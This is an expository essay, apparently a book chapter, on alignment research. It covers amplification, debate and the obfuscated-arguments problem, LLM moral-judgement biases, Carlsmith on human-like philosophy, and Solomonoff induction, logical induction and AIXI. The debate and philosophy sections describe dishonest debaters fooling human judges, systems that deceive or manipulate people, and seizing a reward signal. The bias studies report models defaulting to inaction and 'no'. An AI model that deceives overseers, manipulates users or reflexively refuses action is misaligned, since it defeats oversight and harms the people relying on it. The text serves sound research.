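Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI, doubted that many modest thinkers working together could match a great one. He imagined helpers who each work for a single day, starting out knowing arithmetic and able to learn algebra by evening. He asked how they could invent Hessian-free optimisation, a way of training neural networks that requires calculus. They could follow written instructions like clerks and carry out a program, perhaps a brilliant one, but their good intentions wouldn't make it safe, because none of them would understand what it was doing.

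Christiano agreed that safe parts don't guarantee a safe whole. He argued that danger comes from particular kinds of optimisation, such as a search for ways to manipulate people. He planned to start with weak agents that don't optimise in these ways and combine them without introducing such optimisation. He also thought that people who each had only a short time would eventually reach good enough answers, and he wanted to settle the disagreement by experiment.

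Christiano and colleagues note that ten copies of an assistant, dividing a task between them, need to do only 10 per cent better than one copy for the next assistant to have something to learn. If every round brought such a gain, 25 rounds would improve performance elevenfold. But the gains may stop. Yudkowsky compared amplification with a Go program that plays better when it runs for longer, but only up to a point. Training a copy to match the longer run can't take the program past that point, because without the results of games it has no way to distinguish good play from bad.

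His objection is strongest for ideas that take years to absorb. A helper can leave notes for the next one, but a helper who has only a day can't use notes that require a degree in mathematics. Longer working periods would help, but training needs many examples of complete periods, and examples that each take a month of human work are expensive to collect.

A large tree may also find arguments that are persuasive but false. If the person at the top asks for the best case for each tram design, thousands of copies may compare possible arguments, and the one that people find most convincing will win. This is the same problem the manager had with a million plans, except that human-like reasoners now select the arguments. Small flaws in their judgement, such as a weakness for vivid stories, could become large ones in the final answer.

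One defence is to show each helper only short, simple messages, which leave little room for manipulation. But a helper asked only which wording residents would find most reassuring can't tell whether the wording is for a safety notice or a cover-up. *Prize for probable problems*, a contest for objections to Christiano's scheme, awarded Wei Dai $5,000 for a post and discussion that raised a similar difficulty. Dai doubted that a system could easily learn from such small pieces of work to remain open to human correction.

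### Judging an argument one step at a time

The research organisation Ought (2020) tested divided reasoning with people. An expert read a film review by Roger Ebert and made a claim about it that was very likely to be true or very likely to be false. The expert then argued for the claim with subclaims and short quotations, and a second expert added quotations against it. At least four judges rated each step of the argument without seeing the review or the other steps. Ought accepted a claim only if every step passed.

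| What the judges rated | True claims accepted | False claims accepted | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| The claim alone | 2 of 25 | 0 of 26 | 55% |
| The claim with quotations | 9 of 25 | 2 of 26 | 65% |
| Subclaims and quotations, in separate steps | 10 of 24 | 1 of 25 | 69% |

Rejecting every claim would have scored 51 per cent, so the judges got some information from the pieces. But Ought chose the pass marks separately for each row, after seeing the results. With another setting, accuracy in the last row fell to 59 per cent. The difference between the last two rows could easily be due to chance, so the experiment doesn't show that finer division helps.

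The judges disagreed widely about individual steps, but voting can reduce the effect of such disagreement. They also shared a tendency to believe what they read. Most steps received an average rating above 50 per cent, even when the expert had deliberately written a false claim.

Under one of the looser pass marks, the judges accepted nine false claims, and in eight of these cases they had overlooked missing evidence. One claim was that a reviewer was glad a film's political statement had spread worldwide despite a ban in China. The subclaims mentioned the film's politics and the reviewer's excitement that it was spreading. Together they looked convincing, but the reviewer was excited about the film's artistic treatment of history, not its politics. The second expert could reply only with quotations, and so could not directly point out that evidence was missing.

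Ought could fix that rule, and it also suggested better training and larger trees. But the arguments averaged only about four steps and concerned texts that one person can read in a few minutes. If people struggle to divide such a task, they will probably need much better methods, or help from AI systems, to divide the design of a transit network.

### Debate

In a debate, two AI systems argue for opposing answers and a person decides who wins. Geoffrey Irving and others proposed this as a training method in 2018. Amplification gives each smaller question to an independent copy of the assistant, while debate gives it to a debater who is trying to win.

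*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from programming. One system writes a large change to a program, and another claims that a particular function returns the wrong value. The first system defends the function by tracing its steps. The second disputes one step, which depends on a library of shared code, and they end up disagreeing about which version of the library is installed. A person can check that without reading the program.

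A tree with three questions at each split and ten levels has 59,049 questions at the bottom. A debate can settle the dispute by following one ten-step path, provided the honest debater knows which path leads to the error. Irving and his co-authors proved that a judge with limited computing power can decide very hard problems this way, but the proof assumes debaters with unlimited computing power.

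### A flaw that neither side can find

Real debaters have limits, and a dishonest one can exploit them. Suppose they are debating whether a number with hundreds of digits is prime, and the number is the product of two large primes. Both debaters can quickly determine that it isn't prime, but no known method can find its factors in a reasonable time.

The dishonest debater claims that the number is prime. She divides the possible factors into ten ranges and asserts that no range contains an actual factor. Her opponent knows that one of these assertions is false but can't tell which. He has a one-in-ten chance of guessing the right range, and she then divides that range into ten more. He will almost certainly lose, although both of them know he is right. Brown-Cohen and colleagues call this the obfuscated arguments problem, and report that it arose without prompting in earlier experiments.

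An earlier remedy, from 2024, was to make the debaters write out the whole argument in a form that a person can judge. This gives up debate's main attraction, which is that most of the argument can stay unwritten.

In the 2025 remedy, one debater, the prover, divides the claim into subclaims, and the other, the estimator, assigns them probabilities. The prover then chooses a subclaim to examine further and says whether its probability is too high or too low. The prover earns a reward only if the direction is right, and the reward depends on the size of the error. The process repeats until it reaches a question that a person can answer.

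In the example, the estimator can say that exactly one of the ten ranges contains a factor and that each is equally likely to contain it. Each of the prover's assertions then has a 90 per cent chance of being true, but the chance that all ten are true is zero. The prover, who created the confusion, now has to find the flaw. To win, she would have to identify an assertion whose probability is badly wrong, but she can't find the factor either. Whichever range she picks, the estimate is probably off by only a tenth, and after another division by only a hundredth.

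### What the proof assumes

Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that an honest estimator can keep a dishonest prover's average advantage negligible, with computing needs comparable to the prover's. For an honest prover to win, she must also be able to answer every subquestion in her own argument, and the argument must be stable. Stability means that if each subclaim's answer changes with a probability of at most *ε*, the conclusion changes with a probability of at most *ρε*, where a smaller *ρ* means a more stable argument.

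If two thirds of the studies of a drug find that it works, a quarter of those positive studies would have to be wrong before the majority disappeared, so *ρ* is 4. A chain of 1,000 steps that must all be correct has a *ρ* of 1,000, because even a 0.1 per cent error rate per step could break the chain every time if the errors never coincided. The method therefore suits conclusions that rest on many independent pieces of evidence. It will reject some sound step-by-step arguments, but it won't accept false ones merely because they are unstable.

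The guarantees weaken quickly as arguments get deeper. With *d* levels of division, the proof guarantees an honest prover an average reward of at least 1/*ρ*^(*d*+1), which is 1/256 for a *ρ* of 4 and three levels. In that case, guaranteeing that a trained prover is right more than 95 per cent of the time requires that each of the two conditions fail on no more than about one question in 25,600. The bound on the estimator's computing needs includes a factor of 2^(3*q*), where *q* is the number of subclaims at each split. This factor is 64 for two subclaims and over a billion for ten. These are worst-case bounds, and practical systems may need much less, though this hasn't been shown by the proof.

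The theory is also still changing. The July 2026 revision corrects the main theorem, after three of the paper's authors found an error in the original definition of stability.

### When the debaters outgrow the judge

Most experiments on debate have used language models as both debaters and judges. According to Brown-Cohen and colleagues, the results show some positive signs that debate makes judgements more accurate on standard datasets. However, a judge may do worse with stronger debaters than with today's.

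The proof assumes that the person who answers the last question is always right. Suppose instead that a judge is wrong about 1 per cent of the 59,049 questions at the bottom of the tree, or about 590 of them. A dishonest critic who steers a debate about a true claim to a random question will fool her 1 per cent of the time. A more capable critic can fool her more often, even though she is no less reliable. If he can compare ten questions and recognise any that would fool her, his chance rises to about 10 per cent. With 100 questions it is 63 per cent, and with 1,000 he is nearly certain to succeed.

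An honest opponent might explain the trick to the judge, which would reduce these figures if she understood the explanation. Developers can measure the danger by paying skilled people, or training models, to search for narrow questions that she answers wrongly. Her accuracy on those questions is a better guide than her accuracy on random questions to how she will cope with a stronger debater.

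## Moral and philosophical judgement in cases humans have never faced

A forecast of when a new bridge will open can be checked once it opens, but no later event will settle whether it is fair to charge islanders a bridge toll to reach their hospital. Two people can agree about everything the toll did to traffic, income and hospital visits and still disagree about whether it was fair.

Without such outcomes, developers can't reward a system for correct moral verdicts. The events a forecaster predicts usually don't depend on her methods, so she loses nothing by switching to a better one. But the way people use and extend the concept of fairness may partly determine the right answer, and a system that reasoned about it in an entirely different way might be answering another question. Philosophers dispute this. If moral facts hold regardless of what anyone thinks, human practice is only evidence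 about them, and possibly poor evidence.

### Reflective equilibrium

Philosophers often extend a concept by moving back and forth between general principles and judgements about particular cases. Suppose a philosopher proposes that manipulation means influencing people by anything other than reasons. By that definition, a doctor who speaks gently so that a frightened patient will listen is manipulating the patient, which seems incorrect. The philosopher then tries another principle, that manipulation is influence people would object to if they understood how it worked. But some gamblers wouldn't object even if a casino explained how its machines keep them playing. The philosopher must then either accept that the casino isn't manipulating those gamblers or revise the principle again.

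If the process ends, it ends in reflective equilibrium, a state in which a person's principles and judgements about cases fit together as well as she can make them. She may give up a judgement to keep a simple, appealing principle, as when someone who has always eaten meat decides that eating it is wrong. Two careful people can reach different equilibria, so the method doesn't guarantee a single answer.

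### Human-like philosophy

A trained network has a similar problem with unfamiliar cases. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith argues in *Building AIs that do human-like philosophy* (2026) that developers should therefore care how AI systems do philosophy. He works at Anthropic but writes that he speaks only for himself. He points out that if developers want systems to be helpful, harmless and honest, more capable systems will have to apply those concepts in situations no person has been in.

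Carlsmith uses "human-like philosophy" to mean the kind that people would endorse on reflection, and he leaves open whether it is correct in any deeper sense. One of his examples is the use of pigs in medical experiments. Existing moral practice may not contain a single right answer, and people with the same values might extend them differently. They may still want a machine to settle the question in a way they recognise as their own. An alien species would plausibly develop similar ways of judging whether a new technology is safe, but perhaps not similar ethics. Teaching ethics to a machine may therefore be more like raising someone in a culture than like teaching mathematics. People also reflect in different ways, and Carlsmith doesn't say whose way a system should follow.

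He separates a system's capability to do human-like philosophy from its disposition to reason that way when it acts. Capability worries him less, because a system better than people at every intellectual task would also be able to predict how people would extend their own concepts, though it might not act on those predictions. Reflection could even make a system less safe. For example, a system that began as honest might conclude that other goals outweigh honesty and start deceiving people.

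Developers would find a bad disposition hard to correct because they get so little feedback on moral judgements. Someone who wants to evaluate long-range forecasts can at least practise on shorter ones. Someone who wants to evaluate moral judgements can find out where people agree, but not whether those people are right.

Carlsmith also thinks that some writers on AI safety exaggerate the importance of philosophy. He doesn't want developers to build an AI ruler whose values have to be exactly right. In a system that follows instructions, the concept of honesty only has to withstand the search pressure that the system applies to it. Nobody needs subtle philosophy to see that a system shouldn't kill people or lie about its motives. Many difficult cases matter little, such as whether a self-copying pattern in a computer is alive. When a well-behaved system is unsure what people would want, it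 can often ask them.

### When asking is part of the problem

Carlsmith's main example of a case where asking fails is manipulation. Suppose a health assistant works out that a smoker is most likely to quit if its messages reach her just after she has spoken to her daughter. It can't tell whether this timing would be manipulative, so it considers asking her. It predicts an 85 per cent chance that she will agree if it asks to write when she is most receptive, but 10 per cent if it asks to use her feelings about her daughter to influence her (both figures are invented). Both descriptions are accurate, but the choice between them largely determines her answer, so the assistant can't ask neutrally.

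Parents, teachers and advertisers have some of this power, but none of them can predict and steer reactions as well as a much more capable system could. Some of the system's decisions might also be too complicated to explain to a person, or too urgent to wait for a reply. Carlsmith thinks it would plausibly be an existential catastrophe if AI systems systematically manipulated people, and that our current understanding of manipulation is underdeveloped. Everyone would reject brainwashing, but people disagree about emotional rhetoric.

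In simple cases, developers could have the assistant give the smoker both descriptions, or have a person write the question. These remedies work worst for complicated decisions, which need them most. A complicated decision has thousands of accurate descriptions, so somebody has to choose which to include, and a long explanation gives a skilled persuader more opportunities. A person who writes the question also has to understand the decision first.

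Carlsmith would leave other hard questions, such as who may settle space, until people have trustworthy AI systems to help with them. Questions about manipulation can't wait that long, because the systems that help with the research will already be able to manipulate the researchers. He suggests training models on examples of people extending a concept while dealing with a real situation, rather than on academic papers. This is a sensible start, although none of those people has ever had as much influence over anyone as these systems could have.

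### How stable are models' moral judgements?

A model can extend human concepts sensibly only if its judgements don't depend on irrelevant wording. In *Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making*, Cheung, Maier and Lieder (2025) tested GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 and Llama 3.1 for this dependence. In the first of four studies, the models and 285 Americans answered nine problems that set self-interest against the good of a group and 13 moral dilemmas on subjects such as assisted suicide and whistleblowing.

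In the moral dilemmas, the models showed a stronger omission bias, or preference for inaction, than people did. In the group problems they were more altruistic than people, but mainly when altruism meant doing nothing. 404 Media's *Fine-Tuning LLMs For ‘Good’ Behavior Makes Them More Likely To Say No* reports that people chose the altruistic option about half the time, whether or not it required action. The models also chose it about half the time when it required action, but 99.25 per cent of the time when it didn't.

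The second study, with 474 people, found a further bias in the models, towards answering "no". For example, if someone is on an important call while a roommate is in trouble, a model might answer "no" when asked whether to leave the call and help, and "no" again when asked whether to stay on the call instead of helping. In a third study, with 491 people and everyday conflicts from the online forum Reddit, the gap between "yes" and "no" answers averaged 4.6 percentage points for people and ranged from 9.8 to 33.7 for the four models. *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models* (2025) describes the same lean towards "no", whether that answer signalled agreement or disagreement.

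The last study compared three versions of Llama 3.1 to find the cause. The version trained further as a chatbot showed both biases strongly. The version trained only to predict text did not, and neither did one trained on data from psychology experiments. Imitation of human writing therefore doesn't seem to be the source. Dolan (2025), in *New research reveals hidden biases in AI’s moral advice*, quotes Maier's conclusion that people's ratings of a model's answers are not enough to detect such biases. The comparison covers only one family of models, but the explanation makes sense, because a rater who sees one answer at a time can't notice that the model would also have said "no" to the opposite question.

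Omission bias is less clearly an error. Lee, Song and colleagues (2026), in *OMIT the Action*, give the example of a badly injured deer. In one version a friend will put the deer down only if asked, and in the other he will do so unless someone stops him. A model that declines to act both times leaves the deer to suffer in the first version and lets it die in the second. Lee and colleagues count this as bias, but someone who thinks that causing a death is morally different from allowing one could defend both answers. Answering "no" to both questions about the roommate has no such defence. *LLMs displaying less cognitive bias are not necessarily better decision makers* argues that anyone who removes biases from a model has to make an ethical choice about which ones to keep.

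Lee and colleagues tested eight models, most of them small or a few years old, on 218 pairs of this kind. The models chose inaction in both versions in 6 to 55 per cent of pairs. Larger models did so less often than smaller ones from the same family. In Llama 3.1, for example, the rate fell from 49 per cent in a smaller model to 11 per cent in a larger one. Gemini 2.0 Flash had the lowest rate, but it chose action in both versions in 23 per cent of pairs, which is equally inconsistent. Telling models to consider moral principles before answering reduced omission bias, but sometimes shifted their answers towards a bias for action.

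Newer models still have biases, though of more varied kinds. In *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment*, Huang (2026) put 20 dilemmas to ten Claude, GPT and Gemini models in 1.35 million trials. Huang varied whether the question asked for approval or opposition, which answer came first, and whether the answers were "yes" and "no" or neutral labels such as A and B. On a scale where 1 is the largest possible bias, Claude Sonnet 4.5 without reasoning leaned towards "no" by 0.91, partly because of the word and partly because of its position. Reasoning reduced this by 0.70. GPT-5.6 Luna without reasoning seemed almost unbiased on the usual test, at 0.08, but with neutral labels it had a bias of 0.42 towards affirming whatever the question proposed.

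The wording matters most when a model is nearly undecided. In Huang's analysis, a model has a stance *θ* between −1 and 1 on a course of action, and the wording shifts it by *m* in one direction or the other. The probability that the model endorses the action is

1 / (1 + *e*^(−(*θ* ± *m*)/*s*)),

where a small *s* means that the model answers decisively. Take 0.2 for both *m* and *s*. A model with a strong stance of 0.8 endorses the action 99 per cent of the time under one wording and 95 per cent under the other. A model with a stance of zero endorses it 73 per cent of the time under one and 27 per cent under the other.

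Results from Lee and colleagues fit this pattern. They chose their 218 pairs because a model playing five kinds of moral philosopher gave conflicting verdicts on them. The average rate of omission bias was about 30 per cent on those pairs and 12 per cent on the pairs they left out. Cases that people have never faced will often be contested too, so tests on familiar dilemmas probably understate how much wording will matter in them.

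Huang also found a partial remedy, which was to let the models state their decisions in their own words and have another model classify each one. Two families of classifying models agreed on 99.3 per cent of the answers, and the decisions generally matched the models' numerical ratings of the same options. The models thus have fairly stable views on these dilemmas, and a forced "yes" or "no" distorts them. But the dilemmas are well known and may have been in the models' training data.

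A stable view can still be objectionable. Xu, Zhu and Yan tested nine models in 50,400 trials on dilemmas involving protected attributes, meaning personal characteristics that are unlawful grounds for discrimination. They found significant biases in every model.

### Dai's three options

Wei Dai, who criticised Conjecture's trust in human institutions, had earlier considered the problem of philosophical judgement in *Three Approaches to “Friendliness”* (2013). He was writing about an AI system powerful enough to shape the whole future, the kind Carlsmith would rather not build. Such a system would need answers in ethics, philosophy of mind, decision theory and many other areas, and Dai saw three ways to provide them.

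People could solve philosophical problems themselves and build the answers into the system. This would be difficult because philosophers have worked on some of these problems for centuries without agreeing, and the builders would have to anticipate every philosophical problem the system might meet. Dai mentions one foreseeable problem, what happens to ethics when minds can be copied, and worries about the problems that people can't foresee.

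Another option is for the system to consult human philosophers as a black box, perhaps by simulating their minds, without anyone understanding how they do philosophy. Amplification relies on human judgement in a similar way. Dai objected that builders can't easily test or repair something they don't understand. In the designs he knew, the system would also need superhuman power before it could run the simulations and get its first philosophical answer. Nobody could safely test it beforehand, and nothing would guarantee that it behaved well before then.

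A commenter replied that builders could test the two parts separately, by checking that the AI system correctly runs simple programs and by checking the simulated philosophers once people had learned to simulate brains. Dai was fairly convinced by one objection to waiting for brain simulation, which was that cruder AI systems modelled on the brain would probably arrive before accurate simulations.

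The remaining option is to work out what doing philosophy consists of and write it down as an algorithm. Dai thought this might be the most promising. So few people had tried it that there was no strong evidence that people couldn't do it, but he saw no progress. An error in the algorithm could affect every answer it produced, and the builders would have no independent answers to check them against.

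### Philosophers who grade their successors

Two later proposals aim to produce better philosophy than human philosophers do, without first explaining what philosophy is. The first relies on the fact that people can often recognise better philosophy than they can write. Philosophers would grade AI systems on their reasoning, and developers would train the systems on those grades until they were somewhat better than the philosophers. Those systems would then grade the next generation, and so on. The blogger Matthew Adelstein, writing as Bentham's Bulldog in *Can AI do philosophy?*, calls this an "escalating ladder". He places current models above most undergraduates and below doctoral students. He thinks there is perhaps a 60 per cent chance that people could, in principle, build systems that find the right answers to important moral questions.

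The ladder works only if every generation can recognise reasoning better than its own. If each generation has a 95 per cent chance of doing so, independently of the others, the chance that ten in a row succeed is about 60 per cent. Adelstein thinks it would be a bit surprising if this ability suddenly disappeared at some level. According to the research organisation Forethought, Fin Moorhouse, who interviewed him for its podcast, doubted that systems could grade one another as well as the plan requires. They also discussed whether anyone could tell that a system had become superhuman at philosophy.

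Adelstein wants graders to reward skill rather than agreement with their own views. They will struggle to separate the two, because a strange conclusion looks like a sign of bad reasoning. A panel of philosophers in ancient Athens, where Aristotle defended slavery, might well have marked down an argument for abolishing it. If the initial graders penalise correct but strange answers, they may train their successors to do the same.

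Graders may also reward the wrong thing without noticing, as the people who rated chatbots seem to have done. Maier mentions a study in which people rated models' moral advice as slightly more trustworthy and correct than an expert ethicist's, even though such advice can change with the wording of the question. Philosophers are probably more careful, but they too would have to grade answers to several versions of each question to detect these changes.

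Even skilled reasoning might not lead to a single answer. An ideal follower of Kant, who holds that some duties bind whatever the consequences, might reason as well as an ideal utilitarian, who wants the greatest total well-being. Adelstein suggests building several ladders and trusting the answers they have in common. But ladders that start from the same human writing and similar graders may also share mistakes.

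Adelstein's broader reply is that people already know many things that nobody can verify, such as that the universe wasn't created five minutes ago with signs of great age. Evolution selected for reproduction, not philosophy, so whatever gave people this knowledge might also work in machines. This gives some reason for optimism about claims that nearly everyone accepts, but less about disputed ones. Adelstein claims to know the answer to Sleeping Beauty, a probability puzzle on which he admits that others disagree.

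### Choosing methods on checkable questions

In the second proposal, which Bentham's Bulldog attributes to the researcher Carl Shulman, developers would train several superintelligent systems to reason in different ways. One might give more weight to intuitions, for example, and another to simple theories. The developers would test the systems on checkable questions in mathematics, science and forecasting, then trust the most accurate ones on questions that nobody can check.

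This plan assumes that the same ways of reasoning work for both checkable questions and ethics. Suppose one system relies heavily on judgements about particular cases and another prefers simple general principles. On 10,000 checkable questions, the first gets 81 per cent right and the second 84 per cent, a gap too large to put down to chance. The second system may have scored higher because nature follows simple laws, and ethics may not follow such laws.

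Skill at one kind of checkable question doesn't always carry over to another, for example from ordinary to causal forecasts in *CivWorldBench*, and the step from forecasting to ethics is much larger.

The test also can't distinguish between systems that differ only in their values. Suppose developers make a copy of the second system that gives no weight to animals' pain. The copy still gets 84 per cent of the checkable questions right, because no result in physics or mathematics depends on whether pain matters. But the two systems may give opposite answers about experiments on pigs. Adelstein acknowledges that correct answers in ethics may require the right starting intuitions. He hopes that superintelligent systems would have better intuitions than people, who often neglect the scale of a problem because they can't picture it. Better intuitions about scale would remove one kind of error,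 but a system can have an accurate count of the animals suffering and still give their suffering no weight.

Carlsmith's distinction between capability and disposition applies here too. Good results on checkable questions are evidence that a system can reason well, but a system with its own aims could answer those questions honestly and mislead people on the rest, where nobody would catch it. The plan is more convincing as a way to reject methods than as a reason to trust the one that scores best, since a method that is overconfident on checkable questions is probably overconfident on the others too.

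### More time, or more help

By spring 2026, Dai was arguing on the Effective Altruism Forum that philosophical difficulty makes AI safety harder than many people think and gives another reason to pause AI development. He considered the current effort far from adequate. In another comment, he proposed using a pause to work on metaphilosophy, the study of what philosophy is and how it makes progress, or to make AI systems better at philosophy. He argued that many chances to improve the future come early in the development of advanced AI, and that people will lose them permanently unless they pause soon.

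Forethought also interviewed Dai in 2026 and asked whether AI systems' wisdom will inevitably lag behind their skill in coding, mathematics and science. Training on outcomes gives some reason to expect such a lag, because software can grade proofs and programs but not philosophy.

Carlsmith, by contrast, thinks people need to take only the next few steps well, and that reasonably safe AI systems can help with the harder philosophy later. His plan depends on people being able to tell good philosophical help from help that is merely persuasive. If they can't, a pause would give them time to learn, though centuries of unresolved disagreement suggest a short pause might not be enough.

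## Formal theories of prediction, planning and self-trust

Dai's third option was to write an algorithm for doing philosophy. Nobody has managed that, but mathematicians have described ideal methods for some narrower abilities, including prediction, planning and trust in a smarter successor. Most of these theories come with proofs, though most also describe reasoners that no computer could run.

### Predicting with every possible program

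Suppose a harbour office records each day whether a drawbridge opens, writing 1 if it does and 0 if it doesn't. After ten days the record is 0101010101. In 1964 the mathematician Ray Solomonoff proposed a way to predict the next entry without choosing a reference class. It considers every program that a computer could run, keeps those whose output begins with the record, and halves a program's weight for each extra bit of length. The probability of a record *x* is

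*M*(*x*) = the sum of 2^(−*ℓ*(*p*)) over all programs *p* whose output begins with *x*,

where *ℓ*(*p*) is the program's length in bits. The probability that the next entry is 0 is *M*(*x*0)/*M*(*x*), where *x*0 is the record with a 0 added.

Two programs that fit the ten days are "repeat 01 forever" and "print 01 five times, then print 1 forever". If, for illustration, the first is 20 bits long and the second is 28, the first gets 2⁸, or 256, times the weight of the second. If these were the only two programs, the chance of a 0 on day 11 would be 256/257, or 99.6 per cent. If the bridge opened on day 11, that would rule out the shorter program, and the longer one would have all the weight.

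Sterkenburg (2026) sets out a strong guarantee for the method in *Solomonoff Induction*. If any computable process generates the record, even one that involves chance, the predictions converge to the true probabilities with probability 1. If the process involves no chance, a limit on the number of mistakes is easy to work out. Suppose a 20-bit program generates the record. *M* then gives the record a probability of at least 2⁻²⁰, however long it grows. Each wrong prediction means that *M* gave the actual entry a probability of 50 per cent or less, which at least halves the probability of the whole record. The method can therefore make at most 20 mistakes. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016), Jan Leike's doctoral thesis, points out that a shorter program with the same output would give a better limit, but no algorithm can reliably find the shortest one.

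No algorithm can run Solomonoff's method either, because some programs run forever without printing anything more, and no general procedure can identify all of them. The philosopher Hilary Putnam showed in 1963 that any computable predictor, whatever its formula, fails to learn some computable pattern. For any such predictor, a second program can calculate its forecast and then print whichever entry the forecast makes less likely. The second program's output is computable, but the predictor never gives the right entry more than a 50 per cent chance.

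A computer can approximate *M* by running more programs for longer, but it can't compute how close its predictions are to *M*'s. If it stops by a fixed rule, the result is an ordinary computable predictor, and Putnam's argument applies to it.

The predictions also depend on the programming language. In a specially designed language, "print 01 five times, then print 1 forever" could be a single 3-bit command. If "repeat 01 forever" still needed 20 bits, the first program would have 131,072 times the weight of the second, and the method would assign a high probability to the bridge opening on day 11. One wrong prediction would correct this, and the guarantee of convergence holds in every such language. But a peculiar language can cause many early mistakes, and the guarantee gives no reason to prefer one language to another.

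Sterkenburg therefore doubts that Solomonoff's method can serve as a practical ideal. Any computable predictor counts as an approximation to it in some suitably chosen language, so advice to approximate the ideal excludes almost nothing. He discusses a 2025 study in which Mingard and colleagues found that neural networks with randomly chosen settings tend to compute functions that a common compression method can describe briefly. They likened this to Solomonoff's preference for short programs. Sterkenburg accepts that the finding may help explain why networks generalise well, but he thinks the link with a universal method adds little, because the network still has one particular bias, which suits some data and not others.

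### Betting on mathematics

Unlike real reasoners, Solomonoff's ideal reasoner has no doubts about arithmetic, because it knows what every program prints. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) uses the example of the 87,653rd digit of π. Someone who hasn't calculated it could sensibly give a 10 per cent chance that it is a 7. Standard probability theory doesn't allow this. It requires any statement to be at least as probable as whatever implies it, and in formal logic every statement implies every true one. If the digit is a 7, then 1 + 1 = 2 implies that it is, so a perfectly consistent reasoner must be as sure of the digit as of 1 + 1 = 2.

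Much of the case for following probability theory is that it protects a reasoner from Dutch books, as in the carbon tax example. But a bookmaker who has calculated the digit can exploit anyone who hasn't. Garrabrant and colleagues, then working at or with MIRI, weakened the requirement so that a reasoner only has to withstand betting strategies that a computer can work out reasonably quickly.

"Logical Induction" describes the reasoner as a market. Each day it sets prices for shares in mathematical statements, and a share is worth $1 if the statement is true. A separate, slow process produces proofs. The traders are all the strategies computable in polynomial time, meaning the time needed on day *n* grows no faster than some fixed power of *n*. A trader exploits the market if its possible gains grow without limit while its possible losses don't.

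Suppose the price of "1 + 1 = 2" stays at 50 cents, and a trader buys one share a day. If the statement is proved on day 30, the trader has risked at most $15. After that, the trader gains 50 cents every day, and so exploits the market. A logical inductor is a reasoner whose prices no such trader can exploit.

Garrabrant and colleagues proved that a computer program can be a logical inductor. The program combines the traders into one firm, adding more traders each day and giving each a limited budget. It finds prices at which the firm can gain no more than 2⁻ⁿ dollars on day *n*, whatever turns out to be true. Over all days the firm gains no more than 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + …, or $1. If any trader could exploit the market, the firm could too, so no trader can.

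Such prices exist only because traders must change their orders gradually as prices change. For example, suppose a statement is true exactly when its own price is below 50 cents. A trader that bought at any price below 50 cents and sold at any other price would always make money. A trader that shifts gradually from buying to selling must do neither at some price, and the program can choose that price.

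Many useful properties follow from resistance to exploitation. Suppose a program always prints 0, 1 or 2, but each result takes far longer to compute than the last, and nobody can prove the pattern. A logical inductor eventually becomes nearly certain, by day *n*, that the *n*th result is 0, 1 or 2, even if the result can't be computed until long afterwards. If it didn't, a trader who had noticed the pattern could keep buying cheap shares. For digits of π that no fast method can predict, the probability it gives each possible value settles near 10 per cent, much as a forecaster relies on a base rate when she knows nothing else.

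The algorithm is far too slow to use. It tries one list of prices after another and checks each against every combination of truth values for the statements on the market. With only 50 statements, each list has to be checked against about 10¹⁵ combinations. Garrabrant and colleagues give no overall running time, because it depends on details they left open. They also prove that no computable formula gives the time a logical inductor will take to become nearly certain of a given provable statement. They call their account "theoretically interesting but ultimately impractical". It also leaves out how to decide what to think about, a skill every working mathematician needs.

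### From predictions to plans

A planner has to decide how much each outcome is worth as well as how likely it is. The standard theory is to choose the action *a* with the highest expected utility,

EU(*a*) = the sum of *P*(*o* | *a*) × *U*(*o*) over all outcomes *o*,

where *P*(*o* | *a*) is the probability of an outcome given the action and *U*(*o*) is its value. Suppose a ministry can repair an old bridge now for £10 million, or wait and accept a 5 per cent risk of a collapse that would cost £300 million. If value is measured in money, waiting has an expected cost of £15 million, so the ministry should repair the bridge.

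John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern gave this rule its best-known justification in the 1940s. They assumed that a person can compare any two gambles and that her preferences never run in a circle. They also assumed that no outcome is so good or bad that even the tiniest chance of it outweighs everything else, and that mixing the same third gamble into two others in the same proportion doesn't change which one she prefers. Anyone who meets these four conditions chooses as if she were maximising the expected value of some utility function. The theorem doesn't determine which function she should have or where her probabilities should come from.

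In 2000 the computer scientist Marcus Hutter took the probabilities from Solomonoff. His abstract, which *Lecture Notes on Algorithmic Information Theory* (2025) reproduces, explains that decision theory works when the true probabilities are known and Solomonoff's theory predicts sequences when they aren't. Hutter's model, AIXI, combines the two. It treats every program as a possible world that takes in the agent's actions and returns observations and rewards. At each step AIXI chooses the plan *π* with the highest value of

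the sum of 2^(−*ℓ*(*q*)) × *R*(*q*, *π*) over all worlds *q* that fit what it has seen so far.

A plan specifies an action for every possible series of observations, and *R*(*q*, *π*) is the total future reward the plan would earn in world *q*, up to some time limit. AIXI takes the first action, observes the result and calculates again.

Suppose two worlds remain, one 20 bits long and the other 28. Pulling a lever earns 1 point in the first and loses 500 in the second, while leaving it alone earns nothing in either. The shorter world has 256 times the weight, so AIXI compares a weighted gain of 256 with a weighted loss of 500 and leaves the lever alone.

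### An agent outside its world

AIXI interacts with the world only by receiving observations and sending out actions. In MIRI's research agenda, *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests*, Soares and Fallenstein (2014) object that a real system is part of the world it reasons about, and its computer runs on that world's physics. All of AIXI's possible worlds are computable and AIXI isn't, so none of them can contain AIXI. If it controlled a robot, it could consider dropping an anvil on a table, but it couldn't correctly represent an anvil destroying the computer it was running on. Soares and Fallenstein ask what should replace "every program" as the set of possible worlds when the agent is inside the world, but they don't have an answer.

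They also criticise the use of rewards, because an agent that maximises its reward signal will do best by seizing control of the signal. Scoring the state of the world instead raises another difficulty. Suppose designers want an agent to make diamonds, and define diamond as an arrangement of atoms. If the agent's best model of the world describes quantum fields, the agent needs a way to identify atoms in that model before it can count diamonds.

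AIXI can behave badly even when its assumptions hold. Jan Leike and Marcus Hutter proved in 2015 that an unlucky choice of programming language can make it follow almost any fixed policy forever. Suppose AIXI runs a city's pumps and earns 0.5 points a day by leaving them alone. It initially assigns a 90 per cent chance that any adjustment will ruin the system and earn nothing from then on, and a 10 per cent chance that an adjustment will earn 1 point a day. The expected reward for adjusting the pumps is therefore 0.1 points a day, less than the 0.5 for leaving them alone. AIXI never adjusts them, so it never sees evidence that would change its 90 per cent estimate.

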